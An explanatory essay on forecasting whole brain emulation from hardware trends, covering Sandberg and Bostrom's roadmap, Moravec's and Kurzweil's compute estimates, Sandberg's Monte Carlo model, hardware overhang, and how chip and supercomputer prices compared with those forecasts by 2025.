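# Moore's law and brain emulation: how far faster computers lead, and what better software could add

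## What is a brain emulation, and why would faster computers matter to it?

A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain's parts, and how they interact, closely enough to behave as that brain does. Nobody has made one of a human brain. Much of the literature starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that the two Oxford researchers wrote after a workshop of neuroscientists, microscopists and computer specialists. The basic plan is to preserve a brain, image it in very fine detail, turn the images into software and run the software on a large computer. The price of computing has fallen steeply and fairly steadily for decades, so people began to predict when the last step would be possible, and then when emulation as a whole would be.

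Neurons are the cells that carry the brain's signals. A neuron has branching fibres that collect signals from other neurons, and usually one long fibre, the axon, that sends its own signal onward. A synapse is the junction where an axon passes its signal to another cell, strongly or weakly. Synapses change strength with experience, and most neuroscientists think that much of memory is stored in those strengths. The signal is a spike, a pulse of voltage lasting about a thousandth of a second, which a neuron fires when its inputs push it past a threshold. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so their timing and frequency carry most of the information.

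According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the human brain has 86 billion neurons and between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses (10^14 to 10^15), or about 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron. Neurons recorded in human cortex and hippocampus typically fire 0.5 to 4 spikes a second at baseline, and some reach 10 or 20 when a task engages them.

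The usual estimate of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is uncertain because it comes from only four brains, all male. Goriely notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) that the only other count he could find, which used the same method on five elderly women's brains, averaged about 67 billion, and that the two datasets together support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made the second count, defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (2025). The disagreement hardly matters for emulation, because it is over a factor of less than two, while the uncertainty about how much detail each neuron needs spans many factors of ten.

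### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that lets one machine run another machine's software by reproducing how the other machine works inside. In their usage, an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce a system's outward results, whereas a simulation mimics the results.

They also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of a system at moment t, and I its inputs. A rule f takes the system from one moment to the next, and a rule g turns its state into output:

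x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system simulates the first if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also follows the same step-by-step rule, f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Matching the outputs with a different rule, g, is not enough for emulation.

No emulation would match the original brain's behaviour exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that two copies with slightly different starting points drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation stay within the range of behaviour expected of the original under the same noise. Real brains work despite their noise, so an error smaller than that noise should do no harm.

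Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none, because it would contain whatever physical trace the event had left. The diary contains too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain, since many different brains could have produced the same text.

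(Not everyone uses the words this way. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* denies that language models are brain simulators at all, since their architecture differs from the brain's, much as an aeroplane flies without feathers or flapping. On the 2008 definitions the diary model is a simulation precisely because only its output has to match.)

A simulation can be as big as a brain without being an emulation of one. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny, who grants that researchers can make simulations of that size but denies that these are simulations *of* the brain. A model whose connections were guessed would not copy any particular person's brain, even if it had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain.

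An emulation copies its original at a chosen level of detail and ignores what lies below. An emulation of an old computer reproduces its processor and memory but leaves out the electric currents in its circuits, since the currents make no difference to what the programs do. A brain could be emulated at levels ranging from whole regions through single neurons down to molecules. The most important test of success here is what Sandberg and Bostrom call individual brain emulation, in which the model's activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and the model keeps most of the original's memories and skills. If a dog were emulated, its owner should be able to tell which dog it is. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether an emulation would be conscious or would be the same person as its original, and the argument about hardware does not depend on the answers.

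### Scan, interpret, run

Emulating a brain involves three tasks. The first is scanning, in which technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image every slice. This process destroys the brain. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, and the consensus at the roadmap's 2007 workshop was that each imaged point should measure about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

The second task is to interpret the images. Software has to correct distortions, follow each fibre from slice to slice, find the synapses and identify the types of cell. Then it must estimate how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each neuron fires. The result is a database of cells and their connections that includes these estimates.

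The third task is running the emulation. A computer holds the database in memory and repeatedly applies rules that update the state of every part. It also has to simulate a body and surroundings, so that the emulated brain has something to see and move. Sandberg and Bostrom expect these to need only a small fraction of the computing that the emulated brain needs.

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work differently, into recording the activity of living brains, then mapping brain structure, then emulating the brain with a body. Adding the recording step matters because nobody can yet reliably predict a neuron's behavior from its shape and wiring, and because a model needs to be tested against recordings.

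Brain emulation rests on several assumptions, which Sandberg and Bostrom list. One is computability, meaning that a computer can in principle calculate whatever the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour. Because a computable process can still need more computing than anyone will ever have, they list a separate assumption that some practicable machine can do the calculation.

Brain emulation also depends on scale separation, which means that simple rules can stand in for finer processes without changing behaviour at the larger scale. Lasers have it, so a physicist can predict how the beam grows and decays without following individual atoms. Computers have it too, which is why software emulators work. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep altering the large ones, so leaving them out spoils the prediction. Whether the brain has it is an open empirical question.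 Experimenters can influence an animal's sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances sometimes grow into large effects. That counts against modelling the brain only as averaged groups of neurons, but it leaves open whether a simple rule could replace the chemistry inside each synapse. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the cut-off, below which simple rules would suffice, lies between simple spiking neurons and the chemistry within small compartments of each cell. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation fails if there is no cut-off at any usable scale.

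The appeal of brain emulation rests on the assumption that one can copy a brain without understanding all of it. To write a program that reasons as a particular lawyer does, a programmer would need theories of legal reasoning, memory and language, and nobody knows how long those would take to find. Emulating the lawyer's brain instead requires a list of its parts, their connections and the local rules by which each part responds to its neighbours. If those are right, the reasoning should come out right too, even if nobody can explain it. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of rhythms that run in step across many neurons. If such rhythms matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons will produce them without the modeller having put them in.

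Researchers still have to know which properties of a synapse to measure and what each type of cell does with its inputs. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful emulation requires. Under the assumption, then, researchers need to understand the brain only at the level of cells and synapses, where the list of things to find out is at least finite. Much of the remaining work is measurement and computing, and researchers can estimate how much of each they need, in cubic millimetres to image and operations per second.

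This is why hardware trends looked relevant. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two well-known forecasters of machine intelligence, had already projected when an affordable computer would match the brain's processing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the basic objection that such a computer also needs the right software, which might be very hard to create. Emulation partly answers this objection by copying the software from a brain that already has it. But copying requires scanning the brain and interpreting the scans, and cheap processors can do only part of that work. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise argue that mass markets drive computing forward whether or not anyone wants an emulation, while several of the scanning and interpretation techniques have few users outside the field, weak funding and no trend to extrapolate.

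### Moore's law and FLOPS

Strictly, Moore's law is the regular doubling of the number of transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work, on each chip. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noticed the pattern in 1965, and in 1975 he put the doubling time at about two years. It is an observation about an industry rather than a law of nature. People also use the name loosely for the exponential fall in the price of computing. This looser sense matters for emulation because a project buys calculations rather than transistors. Computing can get faster or cheaper even without more transistors on each chip. Builders can speed up a supercomputer by adding processors, and designers can lower the price of a calculation by suiting a chip better to the task.

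The decade time measures the loose trend as the number of years computing per dollar takes to grow tenfold. Tenfold growth takes about 3.3 doublings, so if computing per dollar doubled every two years, the decade time would be about 6.6 years. At that rate, a project that needed a thousand times more computing than it could afford would have to wait about 20 years.

The computing power needed for emulation is usually measured in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. If a model performed one operation for each of 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second, it would need 10^18 FLOPS. A more detailed model would need more, so forecasters' dates for emulation depend heavily on the level of detail they choose.

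Carlsmith stresses that FLOPS are an incomplete measure. A processor sits idle if data cannot reach it in time. He cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed for the synapses in his brain simulation, and so had the computer regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the links between processors have now overtaken raw speed as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammal brains. Computers could therefore reach the FLOPS forecast for an emulation on schedule and still be unable to run it.

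### What better software could add

How well an emulation runs depends on software as well as hardware. "Better software" can mean at least three things, which people often conflate when they argue about emulation.

An efficiency gain lets the same emulated mind run on less computing power. Suppose a program updates every synapse a thousand times a second, although most neurons fire only a few times a second. A programmer who finds a way to skip the idle synapses without changing the mind might cut the computation tenfold. Sandberg and Bostrom left such gains out of their forecast, though they allowed that algorithmic shortcuts might drastically reduce the computation needed.

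Running an emulation faster lets it do more thinking per hour but doesn't otherwise change the mind. An emulated accountant running at ten times normal speed does a 40-hour week's work in four hours and makes the same mistakes she would have made at normal speed.

A capability gain lets a mind do something the original could not do even with much more time. Someone with red-green colour blindness cannot see the missing difference by looking for longer, but an emulation of that person might see it if an engineer altered the emulation to receive and use another colour signal. Intellectual cases are harder to judge, because patience and a notebook can make up for many limits. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation allows for a difference in speed, but a brain with new abilities no longer behaves as the scanned brain did.

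Efficiency and speed are easy to confuse because one can buy the other. Let c be the computing needed to run one emulation at the pace of ordinary life, and C the computing available. If N copies run at s times normal speed, then

N × s = C / c.

If c falls to a tenth, the right-hand side grows tenfold. The owner can then run ten copies instead of one, run one copy up to ten times faster if the processors can exchange signals quickly enough, or run one copy at its old speed for a tenth of the price. Cheaper hardware increases the same fraction by raising C for a given budget, so a tenfold efficiency gain saves exactly one decade time, the wait for hardware to become ten times cheaper. The equation does not cover what the mind could work out given enough time.

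## How does the argument run from Moore's law to an emulated brain?

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument is short:

1. Running a human brain at the level of detail that matters takes some finite amount of computing, C.
2. The price of computing falls exponentially, and will keep falling until a project can afford C.
3. By then, researchers will have scanned a brain and learned how to turn the scan into a working model.
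4. So at about the time C becomes affordable, somebody will be able to run an emulated human brain.

Most of the published arithmetic is about C and the price of computing, because people can calculate those parts. Kurzweil (1992) already outlined the whole argument in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*. He estimated the brain's speed, used Moore's law to predict when a computer would match it, and suggested that scanners would one day map a person's neurons and synapses well enough to re-create them on such a machine.

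A similar argument concerns AI in general, where programmers have to invent the software rather than copy it from a brain. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, find this argument in the work of Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge. In this version, cheap hardware will exceed the human brain within several decades, programmers will probably write human-level software within two decades of that, and so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

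### Two early estimates of C

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it unusually well, and roboticists had written vision programs that did a similar job. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten of these million-point images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

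100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that gives 10^8 MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions per second.

The last step, from retina to brain, is the least certain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that in 1974 he first estimated 10^12 operations per second by counting switching operations in the brain. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, since brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14. His forecast date hardly moved. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 by about 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 by about 2030. The later forecast required a hundred times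 as much computing per dollar, but he could keep roughly the same date because new data showed computing costs falling faster than before.

Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second is probably too low for an emulation. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Under the 2008 roadmap's definitions, such a program would be a simulation of the brain rather than an emulation.

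Kurzweil counted connections. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, repeats the multiplication from his 1992 column:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

The estimate includes one simple calculation per connection, 200 times a second, and no calculations for the neuron's shape or chemistry. Its figure of 1,000 connections per neuron is also at the bottom of Zanichelli and colleagues' range.

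In 1992, Kurzweil based his forecast on the Ricoh RN100, a specialised neural-network computer that handled 128 million connections a second, about 150 million times too slow to match the brain. He argued that engineers would double both the number of computing elements and the speed of each every 18 months, a fourfold gain that compounds to about a thousandfold every seven and a half years. At that pace, a personal computer would be fast enough in about 20 years, in 2012, though he expected sufficient memory to take until 2019. By 2001, he expected $1,000 to buy one brain's worth of computing around 2023. His estimate of the brain's computing power had not changed, so the delay came entirely from his hardware forecast.

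*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives two estimates of the computing speed needed to simulate a brain. A "functional simulation" of all brain regions would take about 10^16 calculations per second, while simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10^19. Kurzweil bases his dates on the smaller figure, but emulation is closer to the second kind of simulation.

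### The roadmap's levels and dates

Moravec and Kurzweil each had to pick one level of detail, and their answers depended heavily on that choice. Sandberg and Bostrom instead made the calculation for eleven levels, from abstract "computational modules" to quantum interactions. They adapted this scale from one that John Fiala had presented at their workshop. The workshop's consensus fell on levels 4 to 6.

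At level 4 the model is a network of simple spiking neurons. At level 5, the electrophysiology level, the modeller divides each neuron into small compartments and computes the voltages and currents in each one. Level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters in every compartment.

For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied three numbers: how many things the computer must track, how many operations it takes to update one of them, and how many updates each needs per second. They then looked for the first year in which $1 million would buy that much computing under each of two price trends. The commodity trend follows ordinary computers and has a decade time of 6.4 years. The supercomputer trend has a decade time of 3.7 years and starts from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that cost about $100 million and reached about 10^15 FLOPS in 2008.

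| Level of detail | Computing (FLOPS) | Memory (terabytes) | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: spiking neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5: electrical compartments | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6: compartments with chemistry | 10^25 | 1,000,000 | 2044 | 2087 |

Take level 6 on the commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10^16 compartments with 100 metabolites in each, so the computer has 10^18 concentrations to track. Updating one takes 1,000 operations, and each needs an update every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second:

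10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOPS.

If $1 million has to buy 10^25 FLOPS, each dollar has to buy 10^19. According to the fitted trend, a dollar bought about 2.33 million FLOPS in 2007. The shortfall is a factor of about 4.3 × 10^12, or 12.6 tenfold improvements. At 6.4 years each, those take about 80 years, which gives a date of 2087.

Some of the other entries are inconsistent. The inputs for level 4 are 10^15 synapses, 10 operations and 1,000 steps a second, which multiply to 10^19 rather than the printed 10^18. The problem is bigger for the supercomputer dates, printed as 2019, 2033 and 2044. Those years fit a budget of about $100 million, the price of Roadrunner. Sandberg and Bostrom's price formula puts $1 million emulations at about 2026, 2041 and 2052, so the printed years are about seven years too early if quoted as million-dollar dates.

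Memory looked like the easier requirement. Sandberg and Bostrom found that memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, which meant that $1 million would buy enough for level 5 by 2019 and for level 6 by 2029. But they warned that the speed of fetching data from memory was taking nearly 19 years to improve tenfold. A machine would therefore need longer and longer to run through everything it stored, which an emulation has to do constantly.

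### How much an error matters

One formula produces all these dates. Let p be the computing that a dollar buys in a starting year t₀, B the budget and D the decade time. Then the budget first buys C in the year

t = t₀ + D × log₁₀(C / (B × p)).

Because C is inside the logarithm, multiplying it by ten adds only one decade time to the date. Correcting the level 4 slip, for example, delays level 4 by 3.7 years on one trend and 6.4 on the other. Even a thousandfold error moves the date by only 11 or 19 years. Kurzweil relied on this when he wrote that being wrong by orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. A larger budget brings the date forward in the same logarithmic way. Sandberg and Bostrom subtract 19 years from the commodity dates for a billion-dollar project, which moves level 5 from 2068 to 2049. They roughly conclude that human emulations should be possible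 before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough, but on the slower trend this holds only for a project with a budget of about a billion dollars.

Nobody knows C even to within a factor of ten, so the date could shift by decades. Going from level 4 to level 6 multiplies C by ten million, which adds about 26 years on the supercomputer trend and 45 on the commodity trend. The published estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected run from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. The lowest is the bottom of a range calculated by Ralph Merkle, who also scaled up from the retina. The highest is from Tuszynski, who treats protein units in the cell's internal scaffolding as bits switching every nanosecond. That difference of sixteen powers of ten amounts to about 59 years on the supercomputer trend and 102 on the commodity trend.

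Emulation might need even more computing power. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists an objection from the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that an emulation would have to simulate the brain at the molecular level and is therefore infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that tracking single molecules would take 10^43 FLOPS, which they estimate would be available in 2111 or 2201. These dates are hardly forecasts, since they assume that one industry keeps up the same rate of progress for a century or two.

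The decade time, D, is outside the logarithm, so an error in it is multiplied by the number of tenfold improvements a project needs. If a project needs 12.6 of them, each extra year in D delays it by 12.6 years. With a budget of $1 million, the projected date for level 6 is about 2052 on the supercomputer trend and 2087 on the commodity trend, and the gap is wider for more detailed emulations. It was uncertain whether either trend would hold after 2008, and that matters more than whether a neuron has 1,000 synapses or 10,000.

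The same formula applies to animal brains. A mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, so if the computing needed scales with synapses, the hardware for a mouse emulation arrives three decade times earlier, 11 or 19 years before the hardware for a human one. A macaque brain has 14% as many synapses, so the hardware for a macaque emulation arrives only three to five years before the human hardware.

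### Adding scanning and neuroscience

The dates so far are only for hardware, and they do not show that premise 3 holds. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to put numbers on all the premises at once. A Monte Carlo model handles uncertainty by picking a random value for every unknown, calculating the result, and repeating this many times, in this case 100,000.

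In each scenario, the program picks a level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology and usually within about one level of it, which determines how much computing is needed. It also picks a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve for the price of computing to random resamples of historical data, so each scenario has its own version of Moore's law and its own ceiling. Serious work on scanning and interpretation begins at a random point within 30 years. Scanning then takes about ten years, give or take ten. The neuroscience, which involves turning a scan into a running model, has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

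An emulation needs all of these, so it arrives with the last of them:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

This rule is the main change from the earlier forecasts. Under it, faster chips bring emulation forward only in scenarios where computing hardware is the last requirement to be met. Hardware came last in 56% of Sandberg's scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg's median date was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. The probability of arrival before 2040 was only 2.4%. The median excludes the 20% of scenarios in which computing levelled off before it was good enough for emulation. Counting those failures, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40% rather than 50%. This figure assumes that the interpretation problem has a solution, and Sandberg thought nobody could estimate the probability of that.

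The results are sensitive to how Moore's law is modelled. When Sandberg replaced the S-curve with a plain exponential, the median moved from 2064 to 2115. The exponential gives a later date, even though it has no ceiling, because it follows the slow average pace of the whole history, while the S-curve can bend to follow the faster growth after 2000. Sandberg also tried a different dataset, from the economist William Nordhaus. The median was slightly earlier, at 2059, but in 51% of scenarios the hardware never became good enough. In the rest, neuroscience replaced hardware as the requirement most often met last.

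Sandberg's forecast also includes no delay for energy limits. He estimated energy use separately and found that most scenarios needed far more energy per emulation than a living brain uses, and some needed more than the world's current electricity production.

Sandberg warned that the model behind these dates largely combines his own guesses and that readers should be very skeptical of it. The model is useful because readers who disagree with a guess can change it and see how the dates change. The guess most worth debating is the one for neuroscience. Sandberg found it hard to make because forecasters usually judge a project by similar past ones, and nobody will know which past projects resemble this one until much of the work is done.

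### Is software the real bottleneck?

The philosopher David Chalmers objects more generally to forecasts based on hardware. In *The Singularity* (2010), he wrote that the history of AI suggested software was the biggest bottleneck to human-level AI, because researchers had not come close to finding the right algorithms. He therefore thought hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive. He also had the sense that most neuroscientists found forecasts based on brain emulation, such as Kurzweil's, overoptimistic.

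Yet Chalmers himself defends an argument from emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long (by which he means within centuries), and that an emulation would be an AI. He concludes that there will be AI before long unless something like a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. This argument doesn't use Moore's law or an estimate of C, so it is much less likely to be wrong than the version with dates, but it is little help in deciding whether to expect emulations in 2050 or 2250.

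Chalmers's version of the argument can also survive objections that would defeat the version with dates. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers can answer that engineers might build a machine that uses the same processes. But if Penrose were right, no number of FLOPS would be enough to emulate a brain, and the roadmap's dates would have no basis.

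The usual reply, which also answers Carlsmith's objection, is that an emulation copies its software from a brain. Kurzweil himself grants that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and calls copying the brain the most compelling way to get the software.

Sandberg and Bostrom add that a modeller tends to need less understanding at finer levels of detail, but more computing. What a whole brain region computes may be very hard to work out, the biophysics of a cell membrane is complex but more tractable, and physicists understand basic mechanics well. So a project that does not know how to summarise a synapse could, in principle, simulate more of its chemistry instead. The cheaper hardware that Moore's law predicts would then make up for some missing neuroscience.

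That trade has limits. A finer model needs far more data from the scan, which more computing does not supply. Researchers also need to understand enough to choose what to measure and to test the result. So I think the reply answers Chalmers's original objection, which was about discovering the algorithms of intelligence, but leaves a smaller software problem.

 In Sandberg's 2014 model that remaining problem is the neuroscience term, the one with the widest spread.

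### Hardware overhang

If software or neuroscience delays brain emulation, computers keep improving in the meantime. Shulman and Sandberg worked out the consequences, first for AI. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), a blog post about their talk, explains the reasoning.

If hardware is the last thing to arrive, the first human-level system will run on about the largest computer its makers can afford, with little capacity left for a second copy. Growth afterwards can go only about as fast as computing gets cheaper. If the software comes last, decades after the hardware was good enough, the first working system will need only a small part of the available computing, and its owners can immediately run many copies or a much faster one. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in its title for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists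 when somebody develops the software.

The claim is conditional, not a prediction about which will come last. Oddly, it implies that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual change, while pessimists should expect a late and abrupt one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth change.

He also thought software might well be the bottleneck. By his account, hardware improved a billionfold between 1970 and 2010 and the number of people in computer science grew twentyfold, but machine intelligence did not improve as radically. Some of the work has to be done in sequence because researchers need the results of one experiment to design the next, so ten thousand people probably cannot do in one year what a thousand can do in ten years.

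Sandberg notes that an overhang can also occur with brain emulations if the neuroscience gets stuck. Suppose $1 million becomes enough to run one emulation at normal speed, but neuroscientists need another 20 years to produce a model worth running. By then, the same $1 million would run about 1,300 copies if the decade time is 6.4 years, or about 250,000 if it is 3.7 years.

In the 2014 model, Sandberg measures this by the overshoot, which is the number of emulations that $1 million can run when emulation first works. He chose $1 million because he estimated that emulations start to compete economically with people at roughly that price. When hardware is the last requirement to be met, the overshoot is between a thousandth of an emulation and one, depending on the project's budget. When scanning or neuroscience is last, it can be enormous. The most densely clustered half of the scenarios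 stayed below a thousand, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth 10^16. Sandberg doubted how seriously to take the largest values, which arise when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes very late.

Whether hardware, neuroscience or scanning comes last also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will be able to emulate smaller animals first, and the public can watch the work progress from mice towards humans over a decade or two. If neuroscience comes last, success may follow a long period of little apparent progress, after most people have stopped paying attention. If scanning comes last, only a few people's brains may be scanned at first, and those people could become the templates for a very large number of copies.

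Even if hardware is the last piece to arrive, the number of emulations may grow less gradually than it seems. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the first emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because nobody will yet know what is safe to leave out. Two participants in their workshop suggested that early emulations might have to go down to level 8 or 9, which include protein complexes, before the field settled at level 4 or 5. By the roadmap's figures, moving from level 8 to level 5 cuts the computing needed by a factor of 100,000. If researchers learned to do that within a few years of the first success, the number of emulations could jump even without an initial hardware overhang.

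Shulman and Sandberg's conditional gives anyone who fears an abrupt change a reason to want scanning and neuroscience to advance faster now, while a single emulation would still strain the largest computers. In 2010 Sandberg suggested working harder on both. The alternative was to slow down Moore's law, and he doubted that anybody would want to do that.

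## Have computers kept to the forecast?

Sandberg and Bostrom's price formula implied that $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOPS, enough to emulate a human brain using simple spiking neurons, in about 2026 on the supercomputer trend and in 2042 on the commodity trend. On the faster trend, $1 million should therefore buy that much computing power by now. Chips fall short by a factor of about six at the coarse precision that AI companies use, and by a factor of several hundred at the precision behind the original supercomputer trend. Memory, which looked like the easier requirement in 2008, now costs more than a hundred times the forecast price.

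### What $1 million buys

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. A 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 different values. Chips can handle far more short numbers per second than long ones, so a FLOPS figure means little unless the precision is stated.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates the computing per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter. By the end of 2025 a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. That unit multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so dividing by the precision gives FLOPS. For $1 million at 8 bits,

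1.4 × 10^12 × 10^6 / 8 ≈ 1.75 × 10^17 FLOPS,

and half as much at 16 bits. Dividing by 64 would give too high a figure for 64-bit work, because AI chips devote little of their circuitry to it. A new American supercomputer, Lux, gives a better guide. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), Lux can reach 20 × 10^18 FLOPS at 8 bits but only 0.317 × 10^18 at 64 bits, a ratio of 63. If the average AI chip has the same ratio, $1 million buys roughly 2.8 × 10^15 FLOPS at 64 bits.

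| Forecast or estimate for the end of 2025 | FLOPS for $1 million |
|---|---|
| Forecast: supercomputer trend | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| AI chips at 8 bits | 1.75 × 10^17 |
| AI chips at 16 bits | 0.9 × 10^17 |
| AI chips at 64 bits (rough) | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| Forecast: commodity trend | 2.3 × 10^15 |

Sandberg and Bostrom took their supercomputer trend from Linpack, a 64-bit benchmark. On that basis the commodity trend came much closer. Only someone who accepts 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic can say that the supercomputer trend roughly held, and even then it ran a few years late. (They worked in 2007 dollars. Allowing for inflation would raise the measured figures by about half, which doesn't change the ranking.)

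The Epoch AI figures also make the hardware look better than it is in practice, because they use each chip's theoretical peak speed and leave out the servers, the network and the building.

The recent rate of improvement lies between the two trends. Epoch AI finds that computing per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, a decade time of 5.8 years, with an uncertainty range of about 4.5 to 7.5 years. It grew almost not at all until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 49% a year, $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOPS at 8 bits in about 2030. In an earlier study of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, all rated at 32 bits, Epoch AI found slower growth, with a doubling time of about 2.5 years and a decade time of about eight years.

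Among the older forecasts, Kurzweil's was that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations a second by about 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 worth of AI chip did less than a hundredth of that, even with 8-bit operations. Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10^14 instructions a second by about 2030. AI chips already exceed that speed per $1,000 if an 8-bit operation counts as an instruction.

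### A billion dollars

For a $1 billion project, the roadmap's formulas bring 10^18 FLOPS forward to about 2015 on the supercomputer trend and 2023 on the commodity trend. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the TOP500 list of supercomputers to pass 10^18 in 2022. It seems safe to assume that Frontier cost no more than $1 billion, because the US government's later $1 billion deal with the chipmaker AMD covers two supercomputers. If so, the commodity trend was again nearly right and the supercomputer trend was about seven years early.

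The supercomputer trend had a flaw from the start. Sandberg and Bostrom measured how fast the top machines' speed was growing, and used Roadrunner's $100 million price to convert speed into speed per dollar. That works only if a top machine keeps costing about $100 million. If budgets grow, the method counts speed bought with extra spending as a fall in the price of computing.

Growth in speed slowed as well. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) ranks LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, first at 2.198 × 10^18 FLOPS. That is about 2,100 times as fast as Roadrunner was 18 years earlier, so speed grew tenfold every 5.4 years rather than every 3.7. If the old rate had held, the top machine would now run at about 75 × 10^18 FLOPS.

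AI companies own larger machines than any of these, at least at low precision, and they got them mostly by spending more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold. Computing per dollar therefore grew only about 1.3-fold a year, a decade time of more than eight years. The largest system in the data, xAI's Colossus, cost an estimated $7 billion. It had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the leader in 2019, for about 35 times the money, though public buyers such as Summit's probably got better discounts.

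At Colossus's price, $1 billion buys about 3 × 10^19 FLOPS at 16 bits. In theory that is plenty for the spiking model, but the model of electrical compartments needs 10^22. Under the supercomputer trend, a $1 billion project would reach that level in about 2030. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI machine of 2030 will reach 2 × 10^22 FLOPS at 16 bits but cost $200 billion. At that rate, 10^22 FLOPS would cost about $100 billion, so the computing may exist on time but at about a hundred times the forecast price.

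### How the chips changed

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor also cut its power use in proportion, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Designers could pack more transistors into the same area and run them faster without the chip overheating. Then voltages stopped falling as they had, and faster clocks produced too much heat. Transistors kept shrinking, but designers used them to add processing units rather than to make each unit faster. The cluster on which Izhikevich ran his brain simulation in 2005 had 27 processors at 3 gigahertz, while LineShine has 13.8 million cores at 1.55 gigahertz.

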